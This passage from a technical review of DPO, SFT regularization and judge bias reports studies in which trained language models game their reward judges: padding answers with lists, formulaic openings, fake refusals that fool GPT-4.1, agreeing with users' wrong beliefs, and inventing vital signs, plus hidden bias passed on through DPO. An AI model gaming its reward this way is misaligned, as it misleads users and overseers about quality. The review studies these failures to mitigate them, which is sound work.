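| AlpacaEval 2.0, corrected for length | 21.2% | 23.3% | 15.4% | 15.5% |

In direct comparisons, RPO beat DPO 56% of the time in the beta series and 54% in the gemma series. With 150 comparisons in each, the standard error is about 4 points. Neither result is convincing alone, but every difference in the table is in the same direction.

Correcting AlpacaEval for length reduces RPO's lead in the beta series from 3.7 points to 2.1, so longer answers may explain part of the lead. A policy that more closely imitates the answers GPT-4 preferred in UltraFeedback could also get higher scores from GPT-4 without giving better answers.

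Tests with known answers avoid this problem. Liu and colleagues ran such tests on the gemma series, with a beta of 0.5 and an SFT loss averaged over tokens and weighted by 0.2. RPO solved 49.9% of the GSM8K mathematics problems, compared with 45.3% for DPO and 45.4% for the reference model. Both methods scored 54.2% on a basic programming test, and DPO scored 0.2 points higher on a set of hard science questions. The SFT loss therefore seems to help with some real skills, though not all.

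### Use in larger training runs

*Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* (2024) made the SFT loss central to training for reasoning. The model writes several solutions to each problem, training pairs correct solutions with incorrect ones, and the process repeats with the improved model. Over several rounds, accuracy on GSM8K rose from 55.6% to 81.6%. DPO without the SFT loss was less accurate, and the correct solutions in its training data became less likely. SFT alone made the incorrect solutions almost as likely as the correct ones.

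Meta's developers adopted the SFT loss for Llama 3, with a weight of 0.2. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) explains that they did this to preserve the desired formatting and to keep the preferred responses from losing probability. The developers also left special formatting tokens out of the DPO loss. They suspected that tokens found in both responses caused trouble because DPO pushes their probability up and down at the same time.

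The SFT loss doesn't always help. *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (2024) added it to a version of DPO for conversations with several turns, and performance got worse. These are the log-probabilities of the responses at one point in the third round:

| Training | Preferred | Rejected | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the SFT loss | −166 | −350 | 184 |
| With the SFT loss | −126 | −222 | 96 |

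The SFT loss kept the preferred responses more likely, but it raised the likelihood of the rejected ones even more, so the policy separated the two less sharply. That may be why performance fell, although the comparison doesn't prove it.

Recent recipes give the imitation loss very different weights. *Atla Selene Mini* (2025), which describes a language model that acts as a judge, tested weights of 0.5 and 1 and chose 1. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) shows how to combine the DPO and imitation losses with equal weights in the TRL software. But *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested five weights from 0.01 to 0.5 on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and found that 0.03 worked best. That weight raised the length-corrected AlpacaEval score from 24.3% to 26.1% and left the uncorrected score unchanged at 21.9%.

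These weights are hard to compare because some developers sum the SFT loss over a response's tokens and others average it. Yuan and colleagues report that at a weight of 0.5, the SFT term was initially about as large as the DPO loss. The DPO loss starts at $\ln 2$, or 0.69, so their SFT loss before weighting must have been about 1.4, which is plausible as an average per token but far too small as a sum over a whole response.

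### Behavior outside the pairs

A policy can keep the preferred responses likely and still change a great deal elsewhere. In *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, Yuan (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on 549 pairs about company filings, using eight random seeds. Both losses were averaged over tokens, and beta and the SFT weight were both 0.5.

By the end of training, the preferred responses were almost exactly as likely as at the start, while the rejected ones had lost about 14 nats per token. The fall in the rejected responses therefore accounted for at least 96% of the gap. Yuan then measured accuracy on three tasks with known answers:

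| Task | Examples in the pairs | Before DPO | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extracting details from a filing | No | 97.5% | 97.0% |
| Writing a call to a software tool | Yes | 98.8% | 95.2% |
| Sorting a question into one of five categories | No | 93.8% | 63.6% |

On the sorting task, the model sometimes invented categories, such as TOTAL_REVENUES_2023_Q2. Yuan didn't test training without the SFT loss, which might have done more damage. But the study shows that an SFT loss on the preferred responses isn't enough to preserve other skills.

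### The convexity objection

The derivation swaps the order of two searches, which is valid only under a convexity condition. For any mixture of two candidate reward functions, some candidate must give an objective value at least as low as the mixture does, whatever the policy. Linear reward functions meet this condition because the average of two linear functions is also linear. Huang and colleagues, who proposed $\chi$PO, object that language models don't meet it. A single neural network can't generally represent the average of the outputs of two networks of the same size.

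The guarantee can fail without convexity. The proof uses the four-response problem on which DPO also fails, where A is a safe choice and the reference policy rarely writes B or C. One of the two candidate reward functions gives B a reward of 1 and C a reward of 0, and the other does the reverse.

If no comparison contains B or C, both candidates fit the data equally well. Their optimal policies swap the probabilities of B and C but give A and D the same probabilities, so the SFT loss is also the same for both. No value of $\alpha$ can break the tie, so training may settle on the same bad policy as DPO.

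The missing candidate is the average of the two reward functions, which gives B and C a reward of 0.5 each. It fits the data equally well and leaves the policy less to gain, so the pessimistic objective would select it. With 100 comparisons and a beta of 0.1, the resulting policy would write A 97% of the time and the worthless response 1% of the time, instead of 60%.

Huang and colleagues conclude that DPO with an SFT loss is insufficient to mitigate overoptimization. They are right that the combination offers no guarantee, but the example is weaker evidence about practice because its model can represent only two policies. With a language model, which can represent many policies between those two, the SFT loss would favor the ones that rarely write B or C, since neither appears among the preferred responses. The experiments are better evidence about ordinary use, and they suggest that the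 SFT loss helps modestly in many cases but does not make DPO safe from overoptimization.

### What imitation does to a judge's bias

Consider again the judge that prefers lists in 60% of otherwise equal pairs. Suppose the reference policy writes lists in 5% of its responses and supplies both responses in every pair. A preferred response is a list if both responses are lists, or if only one is and the judge picks it:

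$$q = 0.05^2 + 2 \times 0.05 \times 0.95 \times 0.6 = 0.0595.$$

Imitating the preferred responses would therefore raise the share of responses with lists only from 5% to about 6%. Even if the judge always picked the response with a list, the share would rise only to 9.75%, because most pairs contain no list.

DPO alone would raise lists to 75% at a beta of 0.1, so the two losses pull toward very different frequencies. If the policy can change only how often it writes lists, their sum is lowest when

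$$\alpha(\mu - q) = 2p(1-p)\,\beta\,\big(0.6 - \sigma(\beta s)\big),$$

where $p$ is the starting frequency, $\mu$ is the final frequency, and $s$ is the change in the log-odds of a list. The left side is the pull of the SFT loss back toward $q$, and the right side is DPO's remaining push. The table also shows the result of a separate calculation for correct answers that start at 5% and that the judge prefers in 80% of otherwise equal pairs. The weight $\alpha$ applies to the log-probability of a whole response:

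| $\alpha$ | Responses with lists | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | More than 99.9% |
| 0.001 | 40% | 99.7% |
| 0.01 | 13% | 31% |
| 0.1 | 7% | 11% |
| 1 | 6% | 8% |

A small weight on the SFT loss nearly halves the lists and leaves almost every answer correct, but raising beta to 0.16 without an SFT loss would do the same. A larger weight does worse than a higher beta. It limits lists to 13% with 31% of answers correct, while a beta of 0.39 would limit lists to the same 13% with 65% correct. Correct answers are rare among the preferred responses too, so imitating them pulls the policy back toward getting most answers wrong.

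Averaging the SFT loss over tokens makes it much weaker. For a 300-token response, a weight of 0.2 on the average loss equals a weight of 0.0007 on the loss summed over the whole response. At that weight, lists would reach 48%.

The result also depends on which model wrote the responses. If they came from other models that use lists 40% of the time, 45% of the responses preferred by the same judge would use lists. Imitation alone would then pull the policy's rate from 5% to 45%, mostly because of the other models' habits rather than the judge's bias. When the policy writes its own training data, the effect of the bias can also accumulate over repeated rounds. With imitation alone, the policy's rate would grow from 5% to 12% after five rounds and 25% after ten.

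Imitation can even pass on preferences that are invisible in the text. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, instructed a teacher model to love cats and had it write sequences of numbers. They then fine-tuned a student model on 25,800 of them. The student named the cat as its favorite animal 3% of the time when training could change all of its parameters, and 87% of the time when training could make only a very restricted kind of change.

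Feng and colleagues found a similar pattern with DPO. From an existing dataset, they selected pairs for which the teacher favored the preferred response more strongly when instructed to hold some bias. Students trained on these pairs picked up the bias more strongly when beta was larger, and not at all when it was small. Feng and colleagues suggest that regularization favors simple solutions, and that a general preference may be simpler to learn than the details of thousands of examples.

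They didn't test DPO with an SFT loss. They also chose the learning rate at which each student showed the bias most strongly, so their results show how much of a hidden bias can transfer rather than how much usually does.

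## How should the strength of regularization be chosen?

Developers should train at several strengths and compare the finished policies using judgments not used in training, preferably from people. As a rough guide from theory, the KL divergence worth allowing grows only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Methods that vary the strength automatically have had mixed results, and none can distinguish a judge's bias from a real preference for quality. If developers can identify a biased feature, they can subtract points for it directly, which limits that feature without restricting the policy's other changes.

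### How much divergence the data can support

A judge trained on few comparisons makes more random errors, so a policy trained against it should stay closer to its starting point. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* works out how much closer. Its model has a large set of possible responses, whose true rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. Any given prompt makes a fraction $p$ of them relevant. With $M$ comparisons and a KL budget of $K$ nats, a policy can raise the average true reward by at most

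$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\; \ln(1+2pM)\}}.$$

The proof combines two limits. The first is $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$, which Mroueh proved for light-tailed rewards. The second comes from the number of responses compared. The $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, of which about $2pM$ are relevant to the prompt, and the comparisons give no information about any others. A policy can therefore do no better than pick the best of those $2pM$, and the highest of $m$ normal draws averages at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln m}$ above the mean. The researchers also construct a case that comes within a constant factor of the bound, and conclude that $K$ should be about $\ln(pM)$.

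The rule allows 12.6 nats if 300,000 comparisons all bear on a prompt, and 5.7 nats if only one in 1,000 of them does. Collecting ten times as many comparisons adds 2.3 nats, and going from 300,000 to 3 million would raise the achievable gain by only about 9%.

The rule also implies a penalty coefficient. If the judge's scores are normal with a standard deviation of 1, the optimal policy has a KL divergence of $1/(2\lambda^2)$, so a budget of $\ln M$ corresponds to $\lambda = 1/\sqrt{2\ln M}$. This gives $\lambda = 0.25$ for $M = 3{,}000$ comparisons and $0.20$ for $300{,}000$. Over the same range, the beta that Huang and colleagues recommend for $\chi$PO when nothing is known in advance would fall tenfold.

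To test the law, the researchers used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters to label between 600 and 300,000 pairs. They trained reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on these labels. For each of 128 new prompts, they kept the response that each reward model scored highest out of $N$, and they recorded the largest gain in gold reward across values of $N$ up to 8,192.

For the smallest reward model, a curve of the form $a + b\sqrt{\ln M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak gain. A plain logarithm explained 99.0%, because the two curves are very similar over this range. Growth proportional to $\sqrt{M}$ or $M$ fit much worse (80% and 57%). With the two larger reward models and noise-free labels, the $\sqrt{\ln M}$ form fit significantly better than the plain logarithm. The evidence that gains grow slowly with $M$ is therefore stronger than the evidence for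 the exact formula.

The experiment is weaker support for the recommended budget, because choosing the best of 8,192 responses gives a divergence of only 8 nats and the researchers didn't train any policies. In the theory, extra budget above $\ln(pM)$ neither helps nor harms, because the proxy reward is the best possible estimate from the data. But a real reward model can have errors that make the extra divergence harmful.

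The law also covers only errors from limited data, because any bias in the gold model counted as quality, as in the experiment by Gao and colleagues. The rule allows more divergence as comparisons accumulate, even though a judge's bonus for lists doesn't shrink. A divergence of 12.6 nats is enough to put four independent features into every response if each started in 5% of them. Each tenfold increase in data then allows enough extra divergence to add another feature that started in 10%. With the coefficients above, a judge with a 60% preference for lists would raise them from 5% of responses to 21% after 3,000 comparisons and 29% after 300,000.

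### Varying the strength

Some methods use a different strength for different examples. An early one is *β-DPO* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2024), which found that the best beta depends on the data. When the two responses in each pair were of similar quality, raising beta from 0.1 to 0.5 lowered a 1.4-billion-parameter model's win rate from 42% to 33%. A higher beta helped when a weaker model had written the rejected responses, which made them easy to tell apart from the preferred ones.

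Their method therefore sets beta for each batch:

$$\beta_{\text{batch}} = \beta_0\big[1 + \alpha(\bar m - m_0)\big].$$

Here $\bar m$ is the batch average of $\beta_0\rho$, where $\beta_0$ is the default beta and $\rho$ is the gap between preferred and rejected responses, and $m_0$ is a running average of $\beta_0\rho$. With $\beta_0 = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, a batch whose average is 1 above the running average gets a beta of 0.15. The method also filters out pairs with unusual gaps. Wu and colleagues report improvements of more than 10% on models of several sizes, with GPT-4 as the judge. They also found that setting beta separately for each pair could make training unstable.

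The gap measures how well the policy already separates two responses, but not why. If the policy learns to write lists early, pairs in which a list won will have wide gaps and raise beta. The same will happen with pairs in which a correct fact won if the policy learns facts early.

He and colleagues set beta for each pair before training starts. Three language models rated how much the two responses differed in quality and how confident they were that the recorded preference was right. The product of these ratings, between 0 and 1, determined where beta fell between 0.03 and 0.3. The instructions told the models not to treat length as a merit. The researchers annotated 59,960 pairs this way and measured length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0:

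| Starting model | Best single beta | Random betas | Combined ratings | Best rating scheme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | 7.45% | 6.02% | 6.82% | 7.55% |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 41.08% | 39.35% | 41.02% | 42.15% |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 32.57% | – | – | 31.23% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 34.80% | 32.02% | 34.19% | 34.19% |

The ratings did better than random betas, so they carry some useful information, but the combined ratings never beat a single tuned beta. The last column has a slight unfair advantage because the researchers picked it from many schemes using the same benchmark but tried only three single betas.

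The direction of the adjustment is also questionable. He et al. give doubtful pairs a low beta to reduce their influence, which works early in training. But a low beta lets the gap grow further. For a 60% preference, the ideal gap is 1.35 nats at a beta of 0.3 and 13.5 nats at 0.03, so after enough training the doubtful preferences could move the policy further than the trusted ones.

Best-of-Tails, the method by Hsu and colleagues, adjusts the kind of regularization instead. It chooses among responses that a fixed model has already written, and gives a response with score $r$ between 0 and 1 the weight

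$$\Big[1 + (\alpha-1)\frac{r}{\lambda}\Big]^{1/(\alpha-1)}.$$

As $\alpha$ approaches 1, this becomes the KL weight $e^{r/\lambda}$. At $\alpha = 2$ it becomes the chi-squared weight $1 + r/\lambda$. With $\lambda = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 1.5$, a response with a perfect score gets 36 times the weight of one that scores zero, compared with 22,000 times under the KL rule and 11 times under the chi-squared rule. For each prompt, the method uses the highest scores to estimate how densely scores cluster near the maximum, and moves $\alpha$ toward 2 when they cluster densely.

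Hsu and colleagues tested this on mathematics and multiple-choice questions, with three language models and four reward models. As the number of samples grew to 1,024, always choosing the highest-scoring answer typically raised accuracy and then lowered it. The chi-squared rule avoided the fall but stopped improving early. Best-of-Tails avoided it too and reached higher accuracy than the chi-squared rule. However, its tail estimates are noisy with fewer than 50 samples, and they can't show whether the high scores are deserved. An easy prompt with many good answers could produce the same estimate as a judge that gives nearly full marks to every list.

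### Penalizing a named feature

A more direct approach is to find out what the judge overrates and subtract points for it. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, do this during training with a system called Dynalize. Every five steps, a large language model reads 32 recent responses, two for each of 16 prompts, along with their reward-model scores. It looks for flaws in the responses that scored above average for their prompt. If it finds the same flaw for at least two prompts, it can add a description of that flaw to a list of penalties. A smaller model then checks every new response against the list, and each flaw it finds lowers the response's score by 0.5 points. Dynalize removes a penalty from the list when no sampled response triggers it.

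The researchers trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model for 200 steps on counseling replies and, separately, on short stories. These are averages over the last 50 steps:

| Measure | Reward model only | With penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Counseling, reward-model score | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Counseling, MindEval (1 to 6) | 3.39 | 3.84 |
| Stories, reward-model score | 12.19 | 10.93 |
| Stories, EQ-Bench (0 to 100) | 56.0 | 60.8 |

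The penalties also raised each policy's peak score, so stopping the ordinary runs earlier would not have closed the gap. Language models graded both benchmarks, but two other judges agreed on the counseling result.

By the end of training, counseling replies had more than four of the listed flaws on average without penalties, almost three times as many as at the start, compared with fewer than two with penalties. About 60% of replies from the unpenalized policy opened with "Okay", and almost all its stories contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. Under Dynalize, opening with "Okay" spread just as fast until a penalty explicitly covered it.

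A KL penalty can't target a feature in this way, because its size depends on how rare the feature was at the start, not on whether the feature is good. In the earlier example, a beta high enough to hold lists to 13% also limited correct answers to 65%. Subtracting the judge's bonus from the score of every list would keep lists at 5% with beta still at 0.1, where almost every answer is correct.

A deduction of 0.5 points on the Bradley-Terry scale cancels only a 62% preference. It would reduce GPT-4 Turbo's bonus for lists from 1.14 to 0.64, and at a KL coefficient of 0.1 lists would still reach 97%.

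Dynalize is also slow to detect rare behavior. A flaw that appears independently in 5% of responses has a 47% chance of turning up for two or more of the 16 prompts at each check, but a flaw in 1% of responses has only a 4% chance. A KL penalty is strongest against rare behavior, so the two methods could complement each other.

Baldo and colleagues also tried to repair the reward model. They added about 15,000 pairs that contrasted good replies with flawed ones, retrained the model, and trained a new policy against it. The benchmark score again rose and then fell, and the new policy's flaws were mostly different from the old ones. The original and retrained reward models were almost equally accurate on test data (78.5% and 78.6%), so their accuracy did not indicate that these problems would occur.

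### Why the training judge is a poor guide

Developers who choose the coefficient $\lambda$ by the training judge's own score will tend to regularize too little. For the ideal policy, the derivative of the average score $\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[r]$ with respect to $1/\lambda$ equals the variance of the scores, which is never negative. The smallest coefficient in a sweep therefore always scores highest unless training goes wrong. In the 60% example, lowering beta from 0.1 to 0.05 raises the judge's average score by 0.1, and the entire gain comes from adding more lists.

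Some published recipes still use the training signal to choose a checkpoint. *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation* (2025) selected the DPO checkpoint with the largest reward margin between accepted and rejected responses. For PPO, it selected a checkpoint that had a high average reward and came before the spread of rewards fell sharply. Stopping before the drop helps preserve variety, but it doesn't detect bias. In the table above, choosing by reward-model score would have picked the worse policy for both tasks.

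By an independent measure of quality, the best beta can be high or low. *Learning from Saturated Data* (2026) trained a model with DPO on pairs that the model had judged itself. The model solved 5.06% of problems on the first attempt with a beta of 0.1, and 13.56% in the best run, which used a beta of 5. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, found the opposite when training story-writing policies with DPO on fresh pairs. A separate gold judge rated the policy with a beta of 0.002 highest, at a peak of 1,122 Elo points, compared with about 378 at a beta of 0.1. The best beta was at the edge of the range in both sweeps, so a more extreme value might have done better.

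A second judge reveals only the errors it doesn't share with the first. If both even slightly preferred lists, adding more lists would look like an improvement. In the experiments by Raychev and colleagues, the training judges were trained on the gold judge's labels, and all the models came from the same family. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the policy's highest-rated checkpoint opened with the same line. Liu and colleagues, whose policies fooled GPT-4.1 with fake refusals, advise against relying on any single judge or benchmark.

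Developers should check a second judge on answers to the same prompt, because two judges can agree on which prompts get good answers without agreeing on which answer to a prompt is better. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) compared GPT-5-mini's scores with those of the stronger GPT-5.2. The correlation was 0.84 over all responses but only 0.54 among responses to the same prompt.

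Human labels avoid biases that only language models have, and choosing a coefficient doesn't require many labels. With 400 comparisons, a win rate has a standard error of about 2.5 percentage points. But if a developer tests seven equally good settings this way, the top scorer will look about 3.4 points better than average by luck, so the winner needs another test on new prompts.

The labeled responses should come from the trained policies, because the starting model may rarely make the errors that training exploits. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this matters when developers use labels to correct a judge. A model answered trivia questions after a user had stated a wrong belief, and the judge rewarded agreement with the user. Optimizing against the judge raised the model's error rate from 3.1% to 37.7%. Correcting the judge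 with 256 labels on the starting model's answers left the error rate above 33%, because 97% of those answers were right.

The researchers then sampled answers from the policy optimized against the judge, giving extra weight to the less likely ones. About half of these answers were wrong, and 256 labels reduced the error rate to 2.1%.

Dandapanthula and colleagues found a similar difference when they trained a model to write clinical notes, using only eight labeled notes to revise the judge's instructions. When the eight notes came from the starting model, 19.8% of the final policy's notes contained three or more invented vital signs. When they were chosen by the new method, 1.0% did, compared with 1.6% before training. A language model supplied the labels in place of physicians, and it rated the better policy only slightly higher than the starting model (0.658 against 0.651).
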